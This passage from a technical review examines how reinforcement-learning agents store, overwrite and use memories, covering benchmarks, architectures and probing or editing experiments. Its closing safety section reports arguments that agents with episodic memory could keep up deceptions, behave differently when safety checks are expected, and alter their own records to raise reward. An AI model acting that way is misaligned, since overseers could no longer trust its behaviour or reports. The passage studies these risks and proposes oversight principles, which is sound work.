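| RetNet | 16 → 56 | 49 → 91 | 0 → 0 |
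| Gated DeltaNet | 17 → 63 | 76 → 97 | 33 → 31 |
| Mamba-2 | 20 → 34 | 86 → 76 | 1 → 1 |
| No memory | 6 → 0 | 35 → 50 | 0 → 0 |

The LSTM was right 50% of the time on MiniGrid-Memory without the bonus and 98% of the time with it. The network could therefore remember the cue once it had learned to look, although the 50% score alone looks like a complete failure of memory. A wider view, which makes the cue hard to miss, raised the score without the bonus to 76%. The drop for Mamba-2 is within the range of chance variation.

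On Mystery Path, the bonus gave every agent more experience of the path, but only some networks could use that experience. The bonus did not help agents reproduce the ten symbols, which appear on a fixed schedule whatever the agent does. No network was best overall. RetNet did well on the path but never reproduced the ten symbols, while the LSTM reproduced them but did poorly on the path. However, all six networks shared one set of training settings, and a gated recurrent unit mastered a different version of Mystery Path in tests by Pleines and colleagues.

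The reward can also stop an agent from gathering anything to remember. When Malegaonkar and colleagues subtracted 1/128 of a point for each step off the path, all six networks fell to 0%, although the best possible policy had not changed. The agents stayed on known safe squares until time ran out. The bonus brought RetNet and Gated DeltaNet back to between 55% and 58%. A small reward for progress along the path raised RetNet to 75% without the bonus, but adding the bonus lowered it to 61%.

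### Slot memories are mostly missing

Among POPGym's 13 models, only the differentiable neural computer has a separate table of slots. The experiments in Memory Gym, MIKASA-Robo, POBAX and the study of exploration bonuses include no model with such a table. Shchendrigin and colleagues compare their own slot-based agent with seven others, of which only the differentiable neural computer, in POPGym's implementation, has a slot memory. The transformers in these comparisons match queries with keys, but they keep a record of every recent step and never select what to write or overwrite.

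Pleines and colleagues left out the Memory Recall Agent and HCAM because neither has public code, and they say that missing code makes results hard to reproduce.

On POPGym, the differentiable neural computer scored about the same as a network with no memory, but this is weak evidence against slots in general. The differentiable neural computer learned from reward alone, as RL-MEM did, whereas MERLIN, the Memory Recall Agent and HCAM all got much of their performance from auxiliary losses. A fair test would compare one of those agents, trained with its auxiliary loss, with a recurrent network trained with the same loss on POPGym or Memory Gym.

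Shchendrigin and colleagues note that most tasks in these benchmarks, like those in Memory Maze, test only whether an agent can keep information unchanged. Two exceptions are Count Recall in POPGym, where the agent has to update running totals of the cards it has seen, and Endless T-Maze, where each new corridor brings a new cue that makes the old one useless.

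## Replacing information that has gone out of date

Suppose the corridor had two panels, a red one at step 10 and a green one at step 300, and only the later panel showed which door to choose. RL-MEM would keep records of both in its table. At the doors, its query for a coloured panel might match both records equally well. They would then get equal weights, and the read-out would be halfway between red and green. Sharpening the read would not help, because equal scores give equal weights at any $\beta$.

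This task requires rewriting as well as retention. In the *ALER* paper, Shchendrigin and colleagues define the two by what an observation does to the correct choice $y$:

$$y_t = F_{o_t}(y_{t-1})$$

If $F$ leaves every choice as it was, as with a blank stretch of wall, the agent only has to retain what it has stored. If $F$ gives the same result whatever the old choice was, as with a new panel, the agent has to rewrite it.

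One way for an agent to break the tie between the two records is to include time in the key, so that the query can favour recent records. If the green panel then matches at 0.9 and the red one at 0.8, green gets 73% of the weight at $\beta = 10$. But a large number of outdated records can still dilute the current one's weight. With nine outdated panels at 0.8, the current one gets only 23%, and $\beta$ has to rise to about 50 to give it 94%.

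The agent could also overwrite the red panel's record when it sees the green one. To do that, it has to find the old record when it writes the new one. First-in, first-out replacement would remove the red panel's record only when memory was full and that record was the oldest.

A third option is decay, which weakens every record a little at each step. If records keep 99% of their strength per step, the green record is 18 times as strong as the red one at step 510, but it has fallen to 12% of its original strength. Without the green panel, the agent would have needed the red record, which would have less than 1% of its strength left.

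### Two memories designed to forget

Fast and Forgetful Memory relies on decay. Morad, Liwicki and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Fast and Forgetful Memory*, replaced the recurrent network with a running sum of past inputs $x_j$:

$$S_n = \sum_{j \le n} e^{-(\alpha + i\omega)(n-j)}\, x_j$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how fast an input fades, and $\omega$ makes its trace oscillate as it ages, which helps the network determine how long ago the input arrived. The memory uses many values of both. Training adjusts them, but they do not depend on the current observation, so a new cue can't make an old one fade faster.

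On a POPGym task in which the agent has to repeat the value from 32 steps ago, the decay rates that mattered for choosing actions settled at about 32 steps. Averaged over all POPGym tasks, Morad and colleagues' agent scored 0.399 with trained decay rates, 0.390 with untrained rates and 0.333 without decay, so forgetting clearly helped, but learning how fast to forget made little difference.

Stable Hadamard Memory lets the observation control what fades. Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Hadamard Memory*, store all records in a single matrix, which they update by

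$$M_t = M_{t-1} \circ C_t + U_t, \qquad C_t = 1 + \tanh(\theta_t \otimes v(x_t))$$

The network computes $v(x_t)$ from the current input, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Each entry of $C_t$ lies between 0 and 2, so it can erase, preserve or strengthen the corresponding entry of the memory. The matrix $U_t$ adds the new content, combined with its key, and the network reads the memory by multiplying $M_t$ by the query.

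Le and colleagues explain that such a memory has to erase because, without $C_t$, a read returns old content along with the new unless the query is unrelated to every old key. A query generally can't be unrelated to all of them once there are many more records than numbers in the query. In their example, an agent erases its memories of picking apples so that it can retrieve a colour code without those memories mixed in.

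Repeated multiplication can make the values in a memory vanish or explode. To prevent this, the agent picks $\theta_t$ at random from a learned set at each step, which keeps the average product close to 1 under certain assumptions. This may make it harder to erase an entry deliberately, since the same observation can weaken the entry with one $\theta_t$ and strengthen it with another.

### Endless T-Maze

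*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tested both memories on a chain of T-mazes. At the start of each corridor, the agent sees a new left or right cue for one step. After that, it receives only its relative position in the corridor until it reaches the junction. The agent gains 1 point for a correct turn, loses 1 point for a wrong turn, and loses 0.01 for every other step. Corridor lengths are either fixed or random up to a maximum.

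The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent completed all the corridors. The last column shows what an agent would score by guessing at each junction.

| Corridors | LSTM | Fast and Forgetful | Stable Hadamard | Transformer | No memory | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, length 10 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
| 3, length 10 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 17 | 16 | 12.5 |
| 5, length 10 | 69 | 100 | 52 | 19 | 4 | 3 |
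| 10, length 10 | 83 | 73 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1, random up to 10 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 57 | 24 | 50 |
| 3, random up to 10 | 98 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 5, random up to 10 | 100 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 10, random up to 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

With ten corridors of random length, the LSTM agent succeeded every time, while the other agents almost never did. With fixed lengths, Fast and Forgetful Memory had a 73% success rate. These success rates exaggerate small weaknesses, because an agent that makes the right turn 90% of the time completes all ten corridors only 35% of the time. In mazes of three or five corridors, the transformer and Stable Hadamard Memory typically completed all but one corridor.

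Shchendrigin and colleagues report averages over ten training runs, each tested on 100 episodes. At least one of these averages must come from fewer runs, because the LSTM's 69% has a standard error of 31 points, and ten scores between 0 and 100 can't have a standard error above 17. Three runs, two of them perfect and one scoring 7%, would give exactly these figures. The difference between 100% and 0% is too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences are uncertain.

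The design of Fast and Forgetful Memory suggests why it depends on fixed corridor lengths. When every corridor is ten steps long, the right cue is always the same age at each junction, but when lengths vary, a cue from eight steps ago could belong to the current corridor or the previous one. If traces lost more than half their strength at each step, the newest cue would always outweigh the older ones, but less than 0.1% of its strength would remain after ten steps.

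But confusing old cues with new ones can't fully explain the zeros, so something else must have gone wrong in training. An agent that remembered only the first cue and made the same turn every time would complete a quarter of the three-corridor mazes. With random lengths up to ten, Fast and Forgetful Memory completed none of them, although it reliably completed mazes with one corridor.

### Color-Cubes

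In Color-Cubes, the agent has to keep a map up to date. It moves around a 5-by-5 grid containing three cubes of different colours and has to touch three target cubes in turn. At the start of each search, it sees the position and colour of every cube and the colour of the target, but this information then disappears. At each step, there is a 30% chance that a cube other than the target jumps to another square.

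The trivial level has only one cube and doesn't require rewriting. At the medium level, a jump reveals the positions and colours of all the cubes again. At the extreme level, it reveals only the positions. If the agent knows that green was the only cube in the top row and now sees that row empty, it can work out that green has moved. It then has to change that part of its map and keep the rest.

On the trivial level, the transformer and the two matrix memories succeeded 100% of the time, the LSTM succeeded 52% of the time, and an agent without memory never succeeded. Every agent scored zero on the medium and extreme levels.

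These zeros are weak evidence about rewriting. At the medium level, the agent gets a complete new map about every three steps, so it seldom has to remember one for long. Shchendrigin and colleagues did not report results for an agent that always sees the colours, as Cherepanov and colleagues did for MIKASA-Robo, so the agents may have failed to learn how to complete three searches in a row, regardless of what they remembered.

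### Is learned forgetting the deciding factor?

An LSTM has a forget gate that depends on the current input, so it can learn to clear an old cue when a new one appears. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that this explains its success. To test this, they compared it with a simple recurrent network without gates and with a gated recurrent unit, using corridors of fixed length. The network without gates succeeded in only a few settings. The gated recurrent unit handled different numbers of corridors and, to a limited extent, different lengths. The LSTM handled new lengths best.

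This is good evidence that gates help a recurrent network, though gates also make the network easier to train. The comparison with the other memories is much less convincing. Shchendrigin and colleagues write that Stable Hadamard Memory has no explicit forgetting mechanism, but the main purpose of its $C_t$ is to erase old content in response to the input. By their argument, Stable Hadamard Memory should have done better than Fast and Forgetful Memory, whose decay ignores the input, but it did worse in most of the fixed-length mazes.

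The transformer scored close to chance even with a single corridor, where there is nothing to rewrite. Its 100-step context easily covered the corridor, and Ni and colleagues' transformer solved T-mazes of up to 1,500 steps. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect the cause was unstable training with sparse rewards. With ten fixed corridors of five steps each, the transformer succeeded 61% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing, so it could learn to use the latest cue in at least some runs.

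The agents also trained under very different conditions. All had two million steps of experience, but the LSTM's settings imply about 39,000 weight updates, compared with about 1,500 for the two matrix memories. The LSTM's learning rate also started six times higher, and it had a much stronger incentive to explore. The researchers tuned each agent separately, which makes the comparison fairer, but a different training setup might have changed the ranking.

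In the *ALER* paper, published in October 2026, Shchendrigin and colleagues reported results for two more memories on the same mazes. S5, a state-space model, applies the same learned matrices to its state at every step, so it has no gate that responds to a new cue. It still succeeded 100% of the time in every maze with more than one corridor, including those with random lengths. The differentiable neural computer can learn to erase its slots and also contains an LSTM, but it scored between 0% and 2% in those mazes.

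An input-dependent forget gate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to solve this task. S5 had six million training steps and its own hyperparameter search, which may have given it an advantage over Fast and Forgetful Memory. S5's multiple layers may also let it select the latest cue without erasing the earlier ones.

None of the agents in the first study has a key-value episodic store like those of MERLIN and the Memory Recall Agent. In a maze with ten corridors of ten steps, either of these two could store all ten cues, so it would have to pick out the newest one when it reads from memory. The results for LSTMs and matrix memories do not show how well it would do that.

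### ELMUR: slots that blend old and new

The transformer in *ELMUR*, which has its own slots in each layer, processes an episode in short segments, and the slots carry information from one segment to the next. Each slot contains a vector and an anchor, the time of its last update. In each layer, a segment goes through these stages:

1. The steps in the segment read from one another, as in an ordinary transformer.
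2. Each step sends a query to the layer's slots and adds the read-out to its own vector. The match includes a learned bonus or penalty that depends on how long ago the slot was updated.
3. After the segment, each slot sends a query to the steps and adds what it reads to its old content. This produces a candidate for its new content.
4. The layer updates only one slot. It fills an empty slot if there is one, and otherwise chooses the slot it updated longest ago.

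Researchers call reads between two different sets of vectors, as in stages 2 and 3, cross-attention. *ELMUR* calls the replacement rule "least recently used", but reading a slot does not protect it. The slots simply take turns, much as they do under first in, first out. The difference is that a full memory blends the candidate $\tilde m$ with the old content $m$:

$$m \leftarrow \lambda \tilde m + (1-\lambda)\,m$$

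After $k$ updates, the old content has a direct weight of $(1-\lambda)^k$. With $M$ slots and segments of $L$ steps, this weight halves after

$$H_{0.5} = M L\, \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\lambda)}$$

steps. The T-maze agent had two slots per layer, segments of ten steps and $\lambda = 0.05$, so the weight halves about every 270 steps.

This agent solved the million-step corridors every time, even though the direct weight of the original record would be practically zero by the end. The cue must have survived because each candidate starts from the slot's old content, so the agent keeps copying the cue forward. In that respect, its slots are more like a slowly changing recurrent state than separate records of past moments.

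Setting $\lambda = 0.05$ helps retention but could hinder rewriting. A single update leaves at least 95% of the old content in place, so a new cue might need many updates to replace an old one. Agents for other tasks used larger values, up to 0.9. *ELMUR* reports no results on Endless T-Maze and lists the fixed blending as a limitation.

On MIKASA-Robo, ELMUR succeeded 29% of the time on average across the 32 tasks, compared with 17% for the next-best method, a transformer called RATE that also carries memory between segments. In TakeItBack, the arm moves a cube to a goal and then has to put it back. ELMUR succeeded 78% of the time and RATE 42%. When the arm had to remember one of three colours, ELMUR succeeded 89% of the time, but with five colours only 19%, about the same as touching a cube at random.

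*ELMUR* reports that its method did best on 21 of the 23 tasks where any method scored above zero. But its detailed results show another method slightly or clearly ahead on five of these, which would mean it did best on only 18. All methods scored zero on the other nine tasks, which test memory for order and for several things at once.

On POPGym, ELMUR came first or tied for first on 24 of 48 tasks. Its scores summed to 10.4, compared with 9.5 for RATE and 9.0 for an LSTM. It did best on the hard version of Repeat First, a retention task, where it scored 0.99 and the LSTM scored −0.50. On the easy version of Count Recall, which requires rewriting, ELMUR scored 0.03, slightly below the LSTM's 0.05 and RATE's 0.07.

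All these agents learned by copying recorded demonstrations, so their results can't be compared directly with those of agents that have to explore to discover which actions earn reward. The POPGym demonstrations came from a gated recurrent unit trained by reinforcement learning. That network's own scores add up to 16.5.

ELMUR's training stops gradients between segments, so errors in later segments can't be used to train what the agent writes to memory in earlier ones. As the method is described, the agent mainly learns to read whatever its slots retain.

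In an ablation on the three-colour task, removing the replacement rule lowered success from 100% to 43%, and sharing one set of slots between all layers lowered it to 45%. Removing the time-dependent bonus lowered it only to 95%, but this task has a single cue, so the agent does not need information about time to separate an old cue from a new one.

### ALER: learning which slot to overwrite

ALER, the agent that Shchendrigin and colleagues introduced in October 2026, learns both reading and writing from reward. It combines an LSTM with ten slots. The LSTM state $h_t$ provides a query, and the read usually concentrates on one slot. A learned gate $g_t$ then mixes the read-out $r_t$ with the LSTM state before the agent chooses an action:

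$$z_t = g_t \circ r_t + (1-g_t) \circ h_t$$

The agent also computes new content $x_t$ from its LSTM state and a separate set of weights $w_i$ for writing. It updates every slot $i$ by

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-w_i)\,m_i + w_i\,x_t$$

The write weights add up to 1. If one weight is close to 1, the agent replaces that slot's content in one step and barely changes the other slots. Unlike ELMUR, it can learn to choose a slot by its content. But it has to write at every step, so an important record lasts only if the agent directs later writes to other slots. If each later step gave that slot a weight of 0.01, 37% of the record would remain after 100 steps.

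ALER succeeded 100% of the time in 15 of the 16 versions of Endless T-Maze and 82% of the time in the other. After training on ten corridors of length 10, it still succeeded every time at length 30. The LSTM's success rate fell below 50% at length 20 and to zero at length 30, so it could rewrite its memory only over delays close to those in training. ALER trained for six million steps, while the published LSTM scores for the original 16 versions came from two million steps of training.

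Shchendrigin and colleagues also tested a third requirement, which they call experience fusion. In Rune T-Maze, a rune in the corridor can reverse the meaning of the cue, cancel the next rune or restore the original cue. An agent that has seen "left" and then a reversing rune has to turn right, so it needs to remember the original cue to work out the new direction. ALER and S5 succeeded at least 99% of the time on each of the five combinations of runes. The transformer matched that on four and reached 92% on the fifth. This is further evidence that its failure in Endless T-Maze came from training.

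ALER's advantage was small when the agents received camera images instead of short lists of numbers. It averaged 70% across ten versions of a grid maze with runes, compared with 66% for an LSTM agent with the same image encoder and training settings.

None of the eight agents exceeded 35% when the junction had eight or 16 branches instead of two. With eight branches, random guessing earns −0.75 on average before step costs, whereas an agent that never chooses a branch loses only 0.20 before the episode times out. An agent that has not yet learned to use the cue therefore does better by not choosing, but then it never learns which branch was right.

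## Finding out what an agent has stored and what it uses

An agent that reliably picks the right door in the corridor must have kept the panel's colour somewhere. We can't tell from its score whether the colour was in a slot, in the recurrent state or in both. To find out, researchers have decoded facts from agents' internal states, recorded which slots they read and timed their routes. More recently, they have begun to alter memories and see whether the agent acts differently.

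### Decoding facts with probes

A probe is a separate classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict a fact from an agent's internal state. No gradient from the probe reaches the agent, so the probe can only find information that is already there.

Wayne and colleagues trained a probe to locate the goal in MERLIN's largest mazes, which cover a grid of 15 by 15 units. The probe, a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, took the state variable $z_t$, the predictor's LSTM state $h_t$ and the predictor's read-outs $m_t$, and gave a probability for each of the 225 squares. Its average error was 1.67 units of horizontal plus vertical distance. If goals were spread evenly over the grid, always guessing the central square would give an error of about 7.5. The error shrank as the agent visited the goal more often. Probes given only the image encoder's output did worse, so the information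 about the goal's position did not come only from the current view.

This probe can't show that the position was in the slots, because its input included the LSTM state. The test of whether an object was good to eat is more specific, since it used the contents of a single row. Wayne and colleagues waited until the agent had eaten the same kind of object twice, so that the retroactive half of the row had time to settle. They collected 25,000 examples and trained a logistic regression, which only weights and adds its inputs, on four-fifths of them. They tested it on the remaining fifth and repeated this until each fifth had been the test set, which gave the 93% accuracy for the retroactive half.

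For the latent-learning task, they trained a separate logistic regression for each time step after the agent returned to the T-maze. These regressions identified the arm with the matching object almost perfectly from the predictor's read-outs alone. The paper gives the number of episodes as 1,000 in one place and 2,000 in another. They left out episodes in which the agent did not reach the final goal, so the result doesn't show what the read-outs contained when the agent failed.

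Even perfect decoding would not show that the agent used the information. MERLIN's policy receives $z_t$ and does its own memory read, but it does not directly receive the predictor's LSTM state or read-outs. Information the predictor retrieves can affect the policy only through later state variables, and some of it may never reach the policy.

Probes can also measure the effect of a single write. In ALER, the slot-based agent of Shchendrigin and colleagues, a probe decoded a new cue from the memory with an accuracy of 0.52 before one write and 0.99 after it. Guessing between the two possible cues would give about 0.5.

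### Memory Maze

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduces Memory Maze, a benchmark that combines a task with a standard set of probes. The agent explores a random maze containing three to six coloured objects. The border of its view shows the colour of the object it must find next. The agent earns a point for touching that object and then gets another target. The layout stays the same throughout the episode, so an agent that remembers it can take the shortest path to each target.

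The table gives average scores after 100 million steps of training. IMPALA is an LSTM agent without slots, and Dreamer learns a model of the environment. Dreamer normally starts each 48-step training sequence with an empty recurrent state. In the version with a carried-over state, each sequence starts from the final state of the previous one.

| Player | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
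| Planner with a perfect map | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, state carried over | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| The same, also trained to locate objects | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

The human scores come from one person, who collected rewards more slowly at the start of each episode than later on, as expected if the task depends on memory. Training Dreamer to predict where the objects were raised its score in the 11 × 11 maze from 31.4 to 44.5 (last row). This suggests that poor memory for the objects had limited its score, although the extra training may also have helped it recognise them.

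For the probes, Pasukonis and colleagues used a scripted explorer to record 30,000 walks of 1,000 steps in each of the smallest and largest mazes. They trained models to predict the images, froze the models, and trained probes to reconstruct either the walls or the positions of the objects. The probes also received the explorer's true position and direction. Only the second half of each walk counted, because a model can't store parts of a maze that haven't yet appeared in its images.

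| Source of the prediction | Walls correct, 9 × 9 | Walls correct, 15 × 15 | Object error, 9 × 9 | Object error, 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the training mazes | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| Current image only | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| Dreamer's model | 89.0% | 80.0% | 8.3 | 39.5 |
| Dreamer's model, state carried over | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| Model trained on the answers | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.3 | 9.2 |

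A wall accuracy of 80% is only slightly better than the accuracy from predicting the average maze. In the large maze, Dreamer's model retained hardly anything about the walls. It retained some information about the objects, as shown by a squared error well below that of a probe that had only the current image.

These probes have four hidden layers because a linear probe could not extract the layout. A network that large might compute the maze layout from any recurrent state that mixes past inputs. Pasukonis and colleagues checked this by probing an untrained model, and the probe did only marginally better than the 80.8% baseline. Most of the information the probe extracted must therefore have come from what the model had learned to store.

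*Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) reports that a later agent, R2I, exceeded the human scores in all but the largest maze after 400 million steps. Pasukonis and colleagues, like Pleines and colleagues, could not test the Memory Recall Agent because it had no public code.

### What the read weights show

Unlike an LSTM, a slot memory lets researchers see which records the agent is reading at each step. Wayne and colleagues matched every row of MERLIN's memory to the agent's location when it wrote that row, so they could plot each read on a map of the maze.

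The predictor's three queries retrieved different kinds of records. One mostly retrieved records from places just ahead of the agent, and another retrieved records from around the goal. The third moved between places on the way, particularly doorways near the goal's room. Nobody had programmed this division, and Wayne and colleagues call it evidence of hierarchical goal-directed behaviour.

To check that the pattern was general, they took five trained agents and measured how far each read was from the goal during the 50 steps before the agent arrived, using 200 test mazes and skipping the first 100 steps of each episode. The same division appeared in all five agents. This result is partly built into the analysis, because they labelled each agent's queries as reading far from the goal, midway or close to it, and any three queries that differ at all can be put in that order. They also reduced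 each read to its average position, so a read divided equally between the agent's location and the goal would count as a read from midway, even if the agent had never been there.

A slot with a large read weight may not have a large influence on the policy. Suppose the policy responds to only one number in the read-out. Slot A has a weight of 0.9 and contains 0.1 in that position, while slot B has a weight of 0.1 and contains 5. Slot A contributes 0.09 and slot B contributes 0.5, so slot B has more influence despite its smaller weight. The network may also ignore the read-out completely.

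The three specialised queries belong to the predictor, so they could help it forecast the next image without guiding the agent's route. In the latent-learning task, the policy itself reads the matching object's record. This is better evidence that memory guides the agent's behaviour, because the result of the read goes straight to the network that chooses the action.

### Shorter routes to a hidden goal

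An agent that remembers where a hidden goal is should reach it faster each time it restarts from a random place. Faulkner and colleagues found that the Memory Recall Agent did this in training and on both holdout levels. An agent that had only memorised one route would not improve like this from new starting points.

The average times for later trips to the goal may exaggerate the improvement. An episode lasts 200 seconds, so the agent can make a tenth trip only if the first nine were fairly quick. The later averages therefore come mostly from episodes in which the goal was easy to reach. Wayne and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing MERLIN, RL-LSTM and RL-MEM on the same 200 mazes and keeping only episodes in which all three reached the goal more than ten times. Only MERLIN became faster on later trips.

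Shorter routes also don't show where the agent keeps the goal's position. The Memory Recall Agent chooses its actions from its LSTM state, which could hold the position without the slots. On the task where Faulkner and colleagues plotted the routes, the LSTM agent without slots did almost as well in training as the full agent, so most of the benefit of memory didn't require slots.

### Tracing a decision back to past observations

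Another approach is to calculate how much a decision would change if an earlier observation were slightly different. Wayne and colleagues did this for MERLIN's return prediction and the current image, and found that the most influential pixels were those of the goal. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, extended the method to all the images in an episode. Their measure, recall density, gives each observation $o_t$ a share of the total influence on the action values at the last step $n$:

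$$\delta_Q(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q(\hat{s}_n, a) \rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q(\hat{s}_n, a) \rVert_1}$$

Here $\hat{s}_n$ is the memory's summary of the episode, and each gradient measures how sensitive the action values are to one image. If three images have gradients of size 1, 1 and 2, their shares are 25%, 25% and 50%.

POPGym Arcade has ten video games, each with a version that shows everything relevant and a version that hides some of it. In the fully visible version, the current image is enough, so earlier images should not affect the estimated values. Wang and colleagues tested seven networks, including recurrent networks and a transformer, and found that images from the first two-thirds of an episode still had a substantial effect, even though the networks had a direct path around the memory. They call this value smearing.

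The researchers then changed past inputs to see how this affected the agent's choices. Adding noise to a single old image could change the preferred action many steps later, and so could shuffling the first few images of an episode. Each shuffled image was itself normal, so the effect must have come through memory rather than the image encoder.

The paired games also separate two effects that a single score combines. The observability gap is how much worse a memory agent does when information is hidden. Memory bias is how much adding the memory changes the score when nothing is hidden. An agent's score on the hidden version is then

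$$\text{score} = \text{score with full view and no memory} + \text{bias} - \text{gap}$$

Two of the networks, Gated DeltaNet and a simplified gated recurrent unit, scored almost the same on the hidden versions, at 0.469 and 0.471. Gated DeltaNet recovered hidden information better, with a gap 0.090 smaller, but its bias was 0.091 worse, perhaps because it was harder to train.

Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, so they can miss an input that the agent uses. Suppose a network computes $\tanh(10c)$ from a cue $c$ that is 1 for red and −1 for green, and opens the red door if the result is positive. At $c = 1$ the gradient is less than a ten-millionth, so the cue appears to have no influence, even though changing it to −1 would reverse the choice.

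### Deleting, swapping and editing memories

The surest way to find out whether an agent uses a record is to change only that record. In the corridor, a researcher could pause the agent at the doors and replace the record of its red panel with a record of a green one from another episode. If the agent then chose the green door, the slot's contents must have controlled its choice. If it still chose the red door, it may have also kept the colour in its recurrent state. As a control, the researcher could swap in a record of a red panel from another episode, which should not change the agent's choice.

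Wayne and colleagues and Faulkner and colleagues both removed whole components and trained new agents without them. This shows whether a component helps, but not which record guided a particular action, and neither group reports a test that does. The closest tests come from recent work on robots and language-model agents, whose memories differ from MERLIN's table.

Deleting an agent's memory is the simplest intervention, but its results are the easiest to misread. *Mem-TTT* (2026) describes a robot policy that stores its history in weights it updates as it acts. On one set of tasks, the policy succeeded 79.1% of the time with its normal memory, 25.6% with the memory of an unrelated episode, and 0.4% with the memory summaries set to zero. Zeros were unlike any input the rest of the network had received in training, so much of that last drop may come from disrupting the network rather than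 from removing what it had stored. *SReWAM* (2026) compared real, cleared and swapped memories while holding the current inputs fixed. The real memory did best on all four groups of tasks, but the differences were not shown to be statistically significant.

An agent can also respond to a changed memory without using the information in it. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested a robot policy called Mem-0 on returning a block to the tray it came from. They built pairs of histories that ended in exactly the same situation but called for different trays. Switching between the two memories changed the policy's movements in all 64 pairs. The policy headed for the right tray 73% of the time, but it was right with both memories and all three random seeds in only 20 pairs. The failures were concentrated on one tray, where it was right only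 11.5% of the time. In another task, swapping the memory changed the movements in all 24 pairs but never changed the choice of tray.

Their tests during ordinary runs gave much clearer evidence that memory can control behaviour. They replaced the whole history of Mem-0 and of a second policy with one that pointed to a different target, and the robot went to that target in all 48 runs of each policy. When they put back the robot's own history as a control, the robot succeeded in 95 of 96 runs.

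Mem-0 keeps its 30 most recent observations and one protected record called the anchor. Zhang and colleagues cleared this memory during a task that involves swapping two blocks, then let the robot continue for a while. Without a repair, the robot succeeded in 6 of 36 episodes. It succeeded in 20 when they restored only the original anchor, the same number as when they rebuilt the entire memory, and in 26 when they left the memory undisturbed. The robot had already refilled its recent observations before the repair, so the anchor was the only part of the memory that still differed.

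Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, added the control that the corridor test needs. They compared swaps that changed the relevant fact with swaps that preserved it:

$$\theta = \rho_T - \rho_S$$

where $\rho_T$ is the share of trials whose outcome changes when the fact changes, and $\rho_S$ is the share whose outcome changes when the fact stays the same. If a robot's memory is merely fragile, both shares may be large but $\theta$ will be near zero.

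That is roughly what happened in a task where a robot had to remember a colour. Exact repeats never changed the outcome in 388 trials, but making the smallest possible numerical change to the stored vectors, together with the procedure for inserting it, changed 11.9% of outcomes. Records of a different colour had no clear effect beyond that of records of the same colour. However, the policy performed close to chance, so it may not have been using the colour at all. The result is therefore more useful as a warning about the method than as evidence about working memories.

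Memories in plain text are easier to edit precisely. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours in a simulated world and wrote down what they learned, including that throwing a rock hard enough breaks it into more building blocks. The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files. The average number of towers it built fell from six to two, the most that the original blocks allowed, while its scores on three other goals did not change. The researchers made this edit to only one agent, but an effect limited to tower building is what we would expect if the agent relied on that text.

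Luo and colleagues paused trained agents in the Coding Agent Memory Gym just after the agents' context was replaced, then altered their saved files. Blanking the files lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and substituting files from a different task lowered it by 11.5. Blanking lowered it most in the shopping tasks, by 29.4 points, which supports the earlier conclusion that the shopping scores depended on memory.

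### Memories that people can inspect and delete

The same techniques matter for safety. DeChant (2025) argues in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that better memory will make agents harder to predict and control. An agent that remembers what it has done and what it has told people can keep up a complicated deception. It could learn when safety checks usually happen and behave differently then. It might also retain private information or imitate a past event it had misunderstood. In DeChant's example, a household robot sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour and later enters the neighbour's flat to get some without asking.

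There is still little evidence for these risks. For deception, DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad is a very crude form of episodic memory, and it may have increased deception by improving the model's planning.

DeChant also expects benefits, because a reliable record of an agent's actions would help people monitor and explain them. The paper proposes four principles:

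- People should be able to understand an agent's memories.
- Users should be able to add and delete them.
- The memories should be separable from the rest of the system.
- The agent should not be able to edit them.

The last principle is needed because an agent whose reward depends on its own account of events could increase its reward by changing that account.

A table of slots satisfies the third principle better than an LSTM does, since anyone with access can remove a row. But the rows are vectors, so reading them takes a probe, which finds only the facts it was trained to find. Deleting a row may also not delete the information in it. In MERLIN, traces of an event also enter the second halves of earlier rows, and the agent may have copied the information into its recurrent state or into later records.

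The fourth principle conflicts with the way many of these agents work. ALER learns to overwrite outdated cues, and the agents in the Coding Agent Memory Gym revise their own notes. Preventing this would take away an ability they need when facts change. A possible compromise is to let the agent edit its working memory while the system keeps a separate log that the agent can't alter. The log would preserve the evidence, but users who wanted the agent to forget something would have to delete it from both the memory and the log.
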